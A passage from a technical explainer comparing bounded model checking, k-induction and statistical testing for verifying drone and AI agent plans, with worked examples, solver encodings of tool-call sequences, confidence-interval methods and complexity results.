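The two numbers can be very different. Suppose a drone moves between neighbouring squares on a 100 by 100 grid. It can reach any square from any other in at most 198 moves, so the diameter is 198. But it can also sweep the grid row by row without visiting a square twice, which takes 9,999 moves.

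The diameter is the smaller number, but it is usually harder to obtain. To confirm it, the checker must show that every state reachable in n + 1 steps is also reachable in n. The recurrence diameter needs only ordinary formulas, which test the simpler question of whether one run exists. TU Graz's *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2024) describes how to find it by asking the solver for a run of n steps that starts in an initial state and never repeats a state, and increasing n until no such run exists. But n can become very large. On the grid, the last formula would have to compare about 50 million pairs of states.

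A checker could skip the calculation and use the total number of states as its limit, but *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* notes that this number grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe a state. A planning model with 40 independent true-or-false facts has about 1.1 trillion states. According to *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, finding the smallest threshold is in general as hard as checking the model without a bound.

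Some models have enough structure to give a usable threshold. Max-plus linear systems describe timing in which each event waits for the latest of several earlier ones, as when a train waits for its connections. For an important class of these systems, the timing eventually settles into a repeating pattern, and the 2019 work on them proves that the threshold is at most the length of the settling phase plus one period.

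### Induction over several steps

*k-induction* can prove a property for runs of any length while looking at only a few steps. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, presented it in 2000. With n again as the number of steps, the checker has to establish two things:

- **Base case.** The property holds in the first n states of every run.
- **Induction step.** Whenever the property holds in n consecutive states, it also holds in the next one. These states can be anywhere in the model, including places no real run reaches.

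With n = 1, this is ordinary proof by invariant. A larger n can succeed where n = 1 fails, because a longer history rules out more of the unreachable states.

Suppose the guarded drone checks its battery only before every second attempt. If the level is at least 22, it makes two attempts in a row, and otherwise it lands. This plan is safe, since two attempts from 22 leave 10. But ordinary induction on b ≥ 10 fails, because a drone with 12 units between the two attempts satisfies the condition, and its next attempt takes it down to 6. No real flight reaches that state, but b ≥ 10 doesn't exclude it.

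With n = 2, the solver must also supply the preceding state. A drone with 12 units between two attempts must have had 18 before the first one, and the check would have made it land. A drone that passes the check has at least 16 units after the first attempt, so its next level is at least 10. A drone that has just completed a pair either lands or has at least 22 units, which leaves at least 16 after the next attempt. The induction step therefore holds. The base case also holds, because the first two levels are 100 and 94 (or 100 and 100, if the operator lands the drone at once). The plan is therefore safe on a route of any length, and nobody had to find the stronger invariant that the level between attempts is at least 16.

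Increasing n doesn't always help. Unreachable states may form a loop on which the property holds, with an exit to a state where it fails. A run can go round that loop any number of times before leaving, so the induction step fails for every n. Requiring all the states in the induction step to be different fixes this. In a finite model, k-induction then proves every true safety property for some n, but this n may be as large as the length of the longest run without a repeated state, which was already impractical on the grid.

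### Limits other than the number of steps

The step limit is harmless for a finite plan without loops, so other limits usually determine what a bounded check of such a plan covers. One such limit is the number of faults. If the drone may suffer at most one failed attempt, a search of 16 steps proves its original plan safe, wherever on the route the failure occurs. Even a longer search under this limit would not cover two failures.

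The range of values allowed for each input is another limit. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) shows why engineers want wide ranges. The developers first ran their drone software on simulated positions and sensor detections, which exercised a smaller share of the statements and branches in several files than they had expected. They also checked code segments with ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs. They left the inputs nondeterministic so that the check could cover every value an input might take, not just those a tester had thought of. An operator can also narrow the ranges, for example to winds below 15 metres per second, but the result then applies only to winds below that speed.

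Limits on size work similarly. For instance, Anthropic's proofs about software libraries cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes. Sometimes checking a small size is enough to cover all larger ones. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) extends the idea of a threshold from steps to data sizes. In its example, a program has two size parameters, s and n, and analysis of the code shows that checking for memory errors at s = 2 alone is enough to cover s. The time saved can be used to check larger values of n, such as all sizes up to 15. The overall result is still bounded, because no such argument is available for n.

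The number of objects in a plan's surroundings can have a threshold too. For example, if a drone follows a fixed route, any collision involves one obstacle and would still happen if all the others were removed. Checking every permitted layout with one obstacle therefore covers all larger numbers, provided that removing obstacles from a permitted layout always leaves a permitted layout. This doesn't hold for a drone that steers around what it sees, because two obstacles may trap it in a corner where one could not. Checking such a drone with up to three obstacles doesn't prove that it is safe with four.

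### Checking every obstacle layout in one query

In simulation, an engineer has to pick particular obstacle layouts. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) lets the solver pick them instead. The paper models a single drone in a bounded three-dimensional space, including mission stages, movement in discrete steps, battery use, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits. The mission starts in an initial state, passes through navigation states and ends in a landing state. An emergency state represents failure, when the drone can no longer recover safely.

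The drone's mission policy is fixed, while the environment is a set of unknowns. If e stands for the positions of all obstacles and no-fly zones along with the altitude limits, the query has roughly the form

Allowed(e) ∧ Init(s₀, e) ∧ R(s₀, s₁, e) ∧ … ∧ R(sₙ₋₁, sₙ, e) ∧ (some requirement fails).

Allowed(e) contains the assumptions about the environment, including the maximum number of obstacles and no-fly zones. A solution is a specific environment and a flight that fails in it, which an engineer can replay. If there is no solution, the policy meets its requirements in every environment the assumptions allow, within the model and its limits.

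Bounded model checking can cover far more layouts than sampling can. In a space of 20 by 20 by 10 cells, there are about 10.7 billion ways to place three one-cell obstacles. A simulator testing a thousand layouts per second would need about four months to test them all, and a random sample could easily miss the few that form a trap. The solver can rule out many layouts with a single deduction, such as "no obstacle below this height can affect the drone". It may still take a long time, because each added obstacle introduces more unknowns.

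The assumptions need as much checking as the policy. If Allowed(e) lets an obstacle occupy the launch pad, the solver will return that layout as a useless counterexample. Assumptions that are too strict are more dangerous. If two of them contradict each other, no environment satisfies both, so the query has no solution and every policy appears safe. A simple precaution is to have the solver first search for an allowed environment in which the drone completes its mission. If none exists, there is an error in the assumptions or the model.

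### Bounded checks for agents that call tools

To unroll an agent's behaviour, the checker needs a description of the steps the agent can take. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, object that model checking assumes well-defined transition functions, which language model agents lack. Nobody can write a usable formula for what a large language model will do next. The usual solution is to leave the language model out and have the solver consider any sequence of tool calls. A result of "no violation" then holds whatever the language model does, but some counterexamples will contain calls that no sensible agent would make.

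*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to build tests of whether agents follow written manuals, such as an airline's service policy. A language model reads part of a manual and writes a list of checks that a compliant sequence of calls must pass and, independently of that list, a model of which calls are allowed in which states. The solver Z3 then searches for disagreements between the two in sequences of up to 16 calls.

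In the encoding, a variable tᵢ records which tool the agent calls at step i. That tool's preconditions must hold in state i, and its effects must hold in state i + 1. Everything not listed in its effects stays the same. Sequences shorter than 16 calls end in idle steps.

One test concerned an employee's request for a monitor that was in stock. The generated checks required the agent to call a tool that checks the inventory and another that assigns a warehouse worker to fetch the item. The model, however, allowed the assignment only after the inventory check. Z3 returned a sequence of two calls that made the assignment first, which passed the checks but broke the model's rule. The repair was to add the missing order as a formula:

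⋁ (tᵢ = check inventory ∧ tⱼ = assign worker), for all 0 ≤ i < j < h,

where h is the limit on the number of calls.

In this example, the result can also depend on the limit. The formula is true as soon as *some* inventory check comes before *some* assignment. With a limit of two calls, only the right order satisfies it, and a new search finds no conflict between these rules. With a limit of three, the agent can assign a worker, check the inventory and assign a worker again. That sequence satisfies the formula even though the first assignment breaks the rule.

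Anand and colleagues chose a limit of 16 steps because most of their test cases needed only a few, and because proving that no conflict exists took significantly longer with higher limits. They acknowledge that the solver may miss conflicts beyond the limit. The final collection kept 285 of the 703 generated test cases. In almost all the others, the automatic repairs left some disagreement unresolved. The solver can't detect an error that appears in both the checks and the model, because the two then agree. The researchers looked for such errors when they inspected the cases that had passed, and found none.

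*MANTRA* then tested agents based on six language models on the 285 tasks. In 76% of the 10,895 failed checks, the agent had omitted a required call or made it with the wrong arguments. Checking the whole plan before execution can reveal such failures. *MANTRA* checks its own test rules, not agents' plans, but its encoding would also suit plans. The checker would set each tᵢ to the plan's next call and leave the unknown database contents to the solver. A plan of twelve calls needs only twelve steps, so the step limit would then exclude nothing.

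*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies bounded search to *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that tell an agent how to do a job. The software that runs the agent approves or denies each call and keeps a log. The solver looks for a session in which something in the outside world changes without an approved call in the log.

The search limit matches the size of the buffer in which the software holds irreversible calls, typically about 100. The software compares the log with the world whenever it empties the buffer. The search covers sessions up to that length, and the comparison at run time covers longer ones. A planner can get a full proof from a short search in the same way, provided that every stretch between checkpoints starts from a state the search has covered. For example, if the drone received a fresh battery after every ten attempts,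 one search of ten attempts from 100 units would cover a route of any length, because no stretch could end below 40.

Metere reports that the Z3 solver took a few seconds to rule out violations in up to 100 calls, for a skill that fetches a web page, stores it and summarises it. How much this establishes depends on the model. If only approved calls can change the modelled world, no violation is possible however many calls are made, so a fast answer is unsurprising. By default, the software released with the paper tries every sequence of calls instead of using a solver, which Metere considers feasible for up to ten permitted capabilities and eight calls, or about 214 million sequences. The example skill has three capabilities, and each call uses either one of them or something undeclared. That makes 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 calls, a 61-digit number, so only a solver could have produced the reported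 result.

Both systems work with short sessions or very simple models. In August 2026, Dantas and colleagues found no study in their survey that had model-checked plans on the scale of realistic long tasks, such as the software repairs in the SWE-bench benchmark, which may take hundreds of actions. The formula grows faster than the limit on calls. The ordering rule from the monitor example compares 120 pairs of positions when the limit is 16 calls, and 44,850 when it is 300. A solver may still handle a formula of that size, but it also has to track everything those 300 calls could change.

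## What does statistical testing establish, and how many runs does it need?

Statistical testing uses sampled runs to bound the probability that a plan fails. The tester doesn't need to know how the planner works. A run passes if it satisfies the specification and fails otherwise. If the runs are independent and their conditions, such as wind or sensor noise, are all drawn from the same distribution, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

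For the drone's original plan, the true failure probability is easy to calculate. The battery falls below 10 units exactly when at least two of the first fifteen attempts fail, which has probability

1 − 0.98¹⁵ − 15 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.035.

So the plan fails on 3.5% of flights, or about one in 28. A tester who simulates 20 flights will see no failures with probability 0.965²⁰ ≈ 0.49, so about half of such tests would not reveal that the plan is unsafe.

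### How many clean runs are enough?

If a plan fails with probability p, then n runs in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out failure rates of p or more needs this probability to be at most δ, the permitted error. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ for n gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the test requires 2,995 clean runs. For small p and 95% confidence, the required number is about 3/p. Twenty clean runs rule out only failure rates above 14%, and ruling out a rate as high as the drone's takes 84.

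The tester has to set the pass rule before starting. Dismissing a failure on run 1,500 as a fluke and restarting the count changes the test and raises its error rate. The tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, but ruling out a failure probability of 0.001 then takes about 4,740 runs.

### Estimating the failure rate

A tester who expects some failures may want to know how common they are. Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959 that the observed failure rate p̂ after n runs exceeds the true rate p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so the probability of an error of at least ε either way is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

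n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. Raising the confidence level to 99.9%, with the margin still at 0.01, about doubles it to 38,005.

The bound has to hold for every possible failure rate, so it requires more runs than necessary. The Clopper-Pearson interval instead uses the binomial distribution itself. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the tester would see the observed number of failures or fewer with probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the rate at which the tester would see that number or more with the same probability. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, report that this method needs at most 9,701 runs for the same margin and confidence, when a plan fails half the time. For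 a failure rate near the drone's, about 1,400 runs are enough.

If 35 of 1,000 simulated flights fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate runs from 2.4% to 4.8%. The Okamoto bound gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points on the same data, which is too wide to rule out a failure rate close to zero.

### Wald's sequential test

Often the operator needs only a decision, such as whether the plan fails too often to launch. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, is designed for this. After every run, it either accepts the plan, rejects it or requires another run. Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* that the tester has to choose two failure rates instead of one threshold, because no test can reliably separate a rate just below a threshold from one just above it. The range between the two rates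 is the *indifference region*, in which either verdict is acceptable.

Suppose the drone's operator wants to accept plans that fail at most 1% of the time and reject those that fail at least 2% of the time. After m runs with d failures, the test computes how much more probable these results are at 2% than at 1%:

(0.02/0.01)ᵈ × (0.98/0.99)ᵐ⁻ᵈ.

Each failure doubles this ratio, and each clean run lowers it by about 1%. The test rejects a plan when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the permitted probability of rejecting a good plan and β that of accepting a bad one. With both set to 5%, these limits are 19 and 1/19. The test accepts a plan with no failures after 291 runs, and each failure requires about 68 more clean runs. By Wald's approximation, the test rejects the drone's plan after about 200 runs on average. Estimating the plan's failure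 rate to within half a percentage point with the Okamoto bound would take 73,778 runs.

The two limits are slight approximations. In this example, either error rate could be as high as 5.3%, although their sum can't exceed 10%. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average for a plan at either edge of the indifference region. Plans inside the region need the most runs, about 1,230 on average when the true failure rate is 1.4%.

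### Unsound intervals

Many statistics textbooks give a simpler interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which approximates the binomial distribution by a normal one. If all 20 of the drone's simulated flights succeed, p̂ and the margin are both zero, so the interval contains only a failure rate of zero. This happens in 49% of 20-flight tests, so the nominal 95% interval contains the drone's true failure rate only 51% of the time.

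Budde and colleagues call a method sound only if its intervals reach the stated confidence for every possible failure rate. Several popular methods, including the textbook interval and the Wilson score interval, reach it only on average over all rates. This average is little help for testing a plan that rarely fails, because the approximation is often worst when the failure rate is near zero.

One survey covers the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers. A tool may let the user set the number of runs, or set the margin of error and have the tool decide when to stop.

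| What the user fixes | Tools with a sound default | Tools with an unsound or unproven default |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | COSMOS and UPPAAL SMC (Clopper-Pearson); C-SMC, Plasma Lab and an earlier version of modes (Okamoto) | FIG, PRISM, SBIP |
| Error margin | Plasma Lab and SBIP (Okamoto) | COSMOS, FIG, HYPEG, modes (earlier version), MultiVeSta, PRISM, SMC Storm, UPPAAL SMC |

Most tools in the second row recompute a confidence interval after each run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with Clopper-Pearson intervals, because the interval's width depends on the number of failures so far. The tool is therefore more likely to stop at some results than at others, and the interval's guarantee no longer applies because it assumes the number of runs was fixed in advance.

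Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval in both settings. To reach a given margin, they suggest that the tester either compute the worst-case number of runs in advance or use part of the permitted error for a rough first estimate, then plan the remaining runs from it. They advise against the Okamoto bound for estimating probabilities because, although sound, it needs too many runs. They built these recommendations into a new version of modes.

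A tester who wants to check results continually can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value, however long the test runs. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) constructs a one-sided version for auditing language models. The auditor can update and report the lower bound on reliability after every sample, and a single counterexample sets the bound to zero.

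Average losses are harder to bound than probabilities. If a plan usually causes no loss but rarely causes an enormous one, a moderate number of runs may miss the enormous loss. In one such model, Budde and colleagues found that a standard 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time. They recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which is sound if the tester knows the largest possible loss. If the loss has no known limit, no method can guarantee an upper bound on its average from samples alone.

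### Rare failures

Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% of its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 384 million runs. Engineers therefore use two techniques that make failures more common in the simulation and then correct the estimate to account for the change.

*Importance splitting* divides a rare failure into stages that are less rare. Suppose each of the drone's attempts fails with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.02. The plan then drains the battery too far on only about one flight in 950,000. But about one flight in 700 has a first failed attempt, and about one in 1,300 of those has a second. The tester simulates flights until enough have had one failed attempt, saves their states, and starts new simulations from those states to see how many have a second. Multiplying the two estimated probabilities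 gives an estimate for the whole failure.

*Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) explains that importance splitting needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state and a score that shows how close a run is to failure. Ideally, a run has a higher score exactly when it is more likely to fail. The number of failed attempts by the drone is a reasonable score but not an ideal one, because a failure on the first leg leaves more time for another failure than one on the thirteenth leg does. Splitting works best with many score levels that are about equally hard to pass. An adaptive version finds these levels during the simulation by keeping a fixed share of the runs, those with the highest scores, at each step.

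A good score is hard to find automatically, and *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) still describes splitting's efficiency as strongly dependent on the choice of levels. Splitting also doesn't help much with a failure that comes without warning, such as a single wrong command in an otherwise normal run, because there are no intermediate stages to score.

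*Importance sampling* changes the probabilities in the model. The tester might simulate the drone with attempts that fail 20% of the time, then give a run with f failed and s successful attempts the weight

(0.0001/0.2)ᶠ × (0.9999/0.8)ˢ.

The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original failure probability, but the method requires knowing the original probabilities and choosing the new ones well. Jegourel and colleagues point out that the error is hard to bound formally unless the changed model is known to be perfect. If the changes make one kind of failure common but another even rarer, the samples may contain none of the second kind, and the estimate will then be too low even though it looks precise.

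Researchers have adapted both techniques to language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, beat plain sampling on small models. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this search often finds no such input for the rarest outputs, so the estimate falls to zero, which is the most dangerous error a safety test can make. The paper instead uses adaptive splitting and focuses on probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to partly written outputs. It uses the model's internal activity to score how likely each beginning is to end in the rare event, then draws more samples from those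 that seem most likely. This method could suit plans written as text, since they also go wrong step by step.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes that rare events don't hinder an exhaustive model checker, because it visits every state, although the number of states may be a problem.

### Choices without probabilities

A simulator can't run a nondeterministic model until someone decides how to choose between the possible outcomes. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) points out that tools such as PRISM and UPPAAL SMC choose uniformly at random. If the drone's model lacked the figure 0.02, half of all simulated attempts would fail, and the plan's estimated failure rate would be 99.95%.

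Random choices in a simulator can also make an unsafe plan look safe. Suppose a software agent's plan depends on twenty yes-or-no facts about its environment and fails for exactly one combination of them. If the simulator picks each fact at random, about one run in a million fails. But if the real environment has that combination, the plan fails every time. A safety check therefore needs the highest failure probability over all possible ways of making the choices.

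The usual model for this is a *Markov decision process*, in which each state offers a choice of actions and each action leads to the next state with certain probabilities. A strategy is a rule for choosing the actions. One approach is to sample many strategies at random, simulate each and keep the worst. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, note that this gives useful lower bounds if near-worst strategies are common. This approach can reveal that a plan is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) extends it to several objectives at once.

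Guarantees in both directions require a different method. The tester counts how often each action leads to each next state and computes an interval for each of these probabilities. An algorithm calculates the best and worst results that any strategy could achieve given those intervals. If the answer is too imprecise, the tester collects more samples. An earlier method with such guarantees would have needed to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update, even for a system with 12 states. Ashok and colleagues reduced the time to minutes on realistic benchmarks. When the possible next states are unknown, their method needs a lower limit on the probability of any step that can occur, because otherwise a step too rare to appear in the samples could still lead to a failure.

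*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identifies an error in most earlier methods of this kind. They used the full permitted error probability again in each round of sampling and stopped when the result was precise enough. This is the same mistake as recomputing an ordinary confidence interval until it is narrow, and it invalidates the published correctness proofs. The paper instead uses confidence sequences, which also make better use of old samples. On average, its tool needed 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

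### Testing learned policies

A learned policy removes much of the nondeterminism because it makes the planner's choices. Gros and colleagues use this in *deep statistical model checking*. At every step, a neural network receives the current state and returns an action, and the simulator then draws the next state at random from the model's probabilities. This leaves no open choices, so the tester can sample runs without looking inside the network. If the network returns an action that is impossible in the current state, the run moves to a "stalled" state, which lets the tester count these errors separately.

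The experiments used Racetrack, a game in which a vehicle must reach a finish line without hitting a wall. The network chooses one of nine accelerations, and with probability 0.2 the choice has no effect. Gros and colleagues estimated the probability of a crash from every cell of three tracks, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest track but above 0.5 from large areas of the other two, even though these were the networks with the best training results.

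Training scores also did not show where the networks were weak. On one track, extending training from 70,000 to 90,000 episodes slightly raised the average score, but the probability of reaching the finish fell below 0.25 in an area near the start. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always began training at the starting line found one route and never learned to drive the other half. When the researchers raised the probability of a failed action from 0.2 in training to 0.5, a network matched the best possible policy only near the finish. An exhaustive model checker had computed that policy for the same model.

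The number of runs needed depended on the quality of the policy. Networks with little training nearly always crashed and well-trained ones usually finished, so both needed fewer runs. Networks in between needed the most, because a binomial estimate is least precise when failures and successes are about equally common.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out that this method needs a formal model that a simulator can execute. A newer tool from Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, *PyDSMC*, removes that requirement by testing policies in any simulator that uses Gymnasium, a standard interface in reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the scores recorded during training mostly lay outside the confidence intervals from separate test runs, and networks chosen at their highest training score often performed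 well below their actual best. The tool offers both sound intervals and the standard unsound ones, so users still have to choose carefully.

### Guarantees for language model agents

Language model agents can give different answers to the same request, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. *AgentAssay* (2026) tests whether an agent's success rate meets a chosen threshold. Its proof that bad agents rarely pass uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, but its software uses the Wilson interval, which Budde and colleagues class as unsound. When failures are rare, this makes little difference to the upper limit on the failure rate. With one failure in 1,000 runs, both methods put that limit at 0.56%. Wilson's lower limit is much too high, but this doesn't help bad agents pass because it makes an agent look worse.

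A more serious problem is that the runs may not be independent. Runs are usually assumed to be independent and to follow the same distribution. This assumption fails if the agent remembers earlier runs, if the provider updates the model during the test, or if the test conditions differ from those in use. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that it is also untenable for language model agents because identical instructions may produce different plans. But if each run starts afresh with the same model and settings, the assumption can hold even though every plan is different. When the plan is already written and a simple program will carry it out, the language model's randomness no longer matters.

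*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a record with no successes establishes about an agent that can try repeatedly. The task is dangerous and made up of several milestones, so a "success" is the harmful outcome. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone and test whether it can pass that milestone. Suppose it fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluators want to show, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%.

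This record is enough for up to 169 attempts in use if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. The limits differ because an agent that starts over needs four successes in a row, and ten attempts contain only seven places for such a run. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes, and there are 210 ways to choose four attempts from ten. An operator who tests a plan with retries therefore needs to know what each retry preserves.

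The guarantee holds only if, at every point in real use and whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher than the one measured in the test. The test doesn't check this condition, and a limit on the average chance isn't enough. Suppose an undetected password leak makes every attempt succeed in 10% of deployments, while every attempt fails in the rest. Separate tests would show a 10% chance at each of two milestones. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 10%.

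*agent-risk* (2026) derives lower bounds on the evidence needed to certify that an agent already in use stays below a harm threshold after a change. It finds that Wald's sequential tests approach those bounds as the permitted error shrinks. Efficient methods for analysing runs therefore already exist, so for these agents too, the main difficulty is getting representative runs.

### Submitting plans until one passes

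The error rates so far apply to a single plan. A planner that keeps submitting new plans until one passes has more chances to get a bad one through. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of bad plans, the probability that it accepts at least one of eight independent bad candidates is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

The share of accepted plans that are bad also depends on how good the planner is. Suppose 90% of its candidates are bad, and a test with 95% confidence passes 5% of the bad ones and all of the good ones. Of every 1,000 candidates, 45 bad ones and 100 good ones would pass, so 31% of the accepted plans would be bad. A sound proof checker rejects every bad plan, no matter how many the planner submits.

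The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error equally among the candidates. For eight candidates and a total error of 5%, each test gets 0.625%. Under the failure-free rule, ruling out a failure rate of 0.001 takes 5,073 clean runs per candidate instead of 2,995. If nobody knows how many candidates there will be, the first test can use half the permitted error, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. The eighth test would use about 0.02% and need 8,537 clean runs.

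These calculations assume that every candidate plan is tested on newly drawn conditions. If the tester reuses the same 3,000 simulated winds and tells the planner which ones caused a failure, the planner can revise its plan until it passes on all 3,000, even though it would still fail in other winds. To prevent this, the tester can let the planner practise on one set of conditions and use a separate set for the final test, once the plan will not change again. If that plan fails, the next one needs fresh conditions and its own share of the permitted error.

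## Which regime copes best as the number of states grows?

Statistical testing copes best, because the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on how many states the model has. Exhaustive search copes worst, because it has to visit every reachable state. A proof by invariant can take the same effort for a hundred states as for a trillion, but only if someone finds the invariant. The computation bounded model checking needs depends on the number of steps and on how hard the resulting formula is to solve.

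### State explosion

A model with n independent yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ states, so every added fact doubles the number. Ten facts give 1,024 states, twenty give about a million, and 270 give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers call this growth *state explosion*.

Adding agents has a similar effect. The guarded drone, which lands when its battery is below 16, has 135 reachable combinations of legs completed and battery level. If several drones fly at their own pace, any combination of their states can occur. Two drones then have 135² = 18,225 joint states, and five have about 45 billion. The operator can check each drone separately if the drones never affect one another, but not if they compete for the same landing pad.

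### What the plan leaves open

The difficulty of checking a plan depends more on how much the plan leaves open than on the size of the model. If the starting state is known and every action has one outcome, a plan of a thousand actions visits at most 1,001 states, even in a model with 2³⁰⁰ states. Finding a plan is much harder. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

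Checking gets harder when the starting state is uncertain or actions have several possible outcomes. Suppose the effects of a plan's actions depend on n facts that are unknown at the start. The actions can then evaluate any logical formula about those facts, one operation at a time, and cause a violation exactly when the formula is false. To prove such a plan safe, a checker must show that the formula is true for all 2ⁿ combinations. This problem is *coNP-complete*. A single failing combination is easy to confirm, but every known method for proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case. With 60 unknown facts, a program that tested a million combinations per second would need about 36,500 years. A SAT solver is often much faster, but it is not guaranteed to be.

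Computing the exact probability that a plan succeeds is at least as hard as checking whether it can fail, because the checker has to determine, in effect, how many combinations of outcomes lead to failure. In 1998, Michael Littman, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed that deciding whether a loop-free plan succeeds with at least a given probability is PP-complete. If the plan has loops, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, because a loop can pass through exponentially many states before it ends.

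Verification can be equally hard without probabilities when there are several agents. Dantas and colleagues point out that model checking takes polynomial time in the size of one agent's model, but is PSPACE-complete in the total size of the models when several agents act together. By contrast, simulating five drones takes about five times as long as simulating one.

Statistical testing avoids these difficulties because it only bounds how often a plan fails. Ruling out failure rates of 0.001 or more takes the same 2,995 clean runs whether the plan depends on 20 unknown facts or 60, but those runs will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs for only one combination of facts.

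### Computing a probability or sampling it

Younes and colleagues compared an exhaustive method with sampling on systems that move between states at random times. They used both to check whether the probability of an event happening within a time limit was above or below a threshold.

The exhaustive method, *numerical model checking*, stores a probability for every state and updates all of them repeatedly until it has covered the time limit t. This takes about q·t updates, where q is the highest rate at which the system leaves any state. Each update uses each of the M possible steps between states once, so the total time is of order q·t·M.

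Sampling with Wald's sequential test takes N runs of up to about q·t steps each, so its running time is of order q·t·N. N doesn't directly depend on the number of states, while M grows at least in proportion to it.

Two of the test systems came from research on queues:

- **Tandem queue.** Messages pass through two queues in a row, each with room for n messages. The question was whether an empty system has less than a 50% chance of filling up within the time limit. The number of states grows with n².
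- **Polling system.** A server visits n stations in turn, and each station can hold one message. The question was whether the server returns to a waiting station in time with a probability of at least 50%. The number of states grows with n·2ⁿ, because each added station may be full or empty.

The numerical method ran out of memory first. It had to store three numbers per state, which limited it to 31 million states in 700 MB, and in practice it handled about 27 million. A thousand times as much memory would allow about 31 billion states, but in the polling system this is enough for only about ten more stations.

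Sampling stores only the current state of the run and never ran out of memory. The plotted results extend to models with around 10¹¹ states for the tandem queue and 10¹⁴ for the polling system.

Larger models can still slow sampling if they make each run longer. In the tandem queue, messages arrived faster as the capacity n increased, so the number of steps per run grew in proportion to n, though more slowly than the number of states. In the polling system, run length levelled off.

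Sampling was slow when the answer had to be precise. For a polling system with ten stations, reducing the permitted error probabilities from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubled the time, but making the indifference region a hundred times narrower multiplied it by a hundred. The time would have risen even more steeply if the true probability had been at the edge of that region. The numerical method could gain precision with almost no extra time. On this small model, the two methods took about the same time when sampling had error probabilities of 0.01% and an indifference region extending 0.00007 on either side of the threshold.

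The numerical method also did better over long periods. In the tandem queue, the probabilities eventually settled, so the program could stop updating them, while sampling had to keep simulating. But sampling runs are independent, so many processors can share them with almost no loss of efficiency.

These comparisons apply only to models in which every choice has a probability. If some choices are nondeterministic, sampling has to search through strategies for resolving them, and the number of strategies can also grow very rapidly.

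### Grouping states

An *abstraction* treats many states as one, so an exhaustive search has fewer to visit. *Predicate abstraction* groups states with the same answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, called predicates, and each group becomes one abstract state. The abstract model has a step from one group to another if at least one state in the first has a step to a state in the second. It therefore includes every run of the original model and usually some extra ones. If no run of the abstract model violates the specification, no run of the original does either.

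For the guarded drone, it is enough to track whether the battery level b is at least 10. This reduces the 135 reachable combinations to one abstract state, "at least 10". No step leads from that state to "below 10", because b ≥ 10 is an invariant of the guarded plan.

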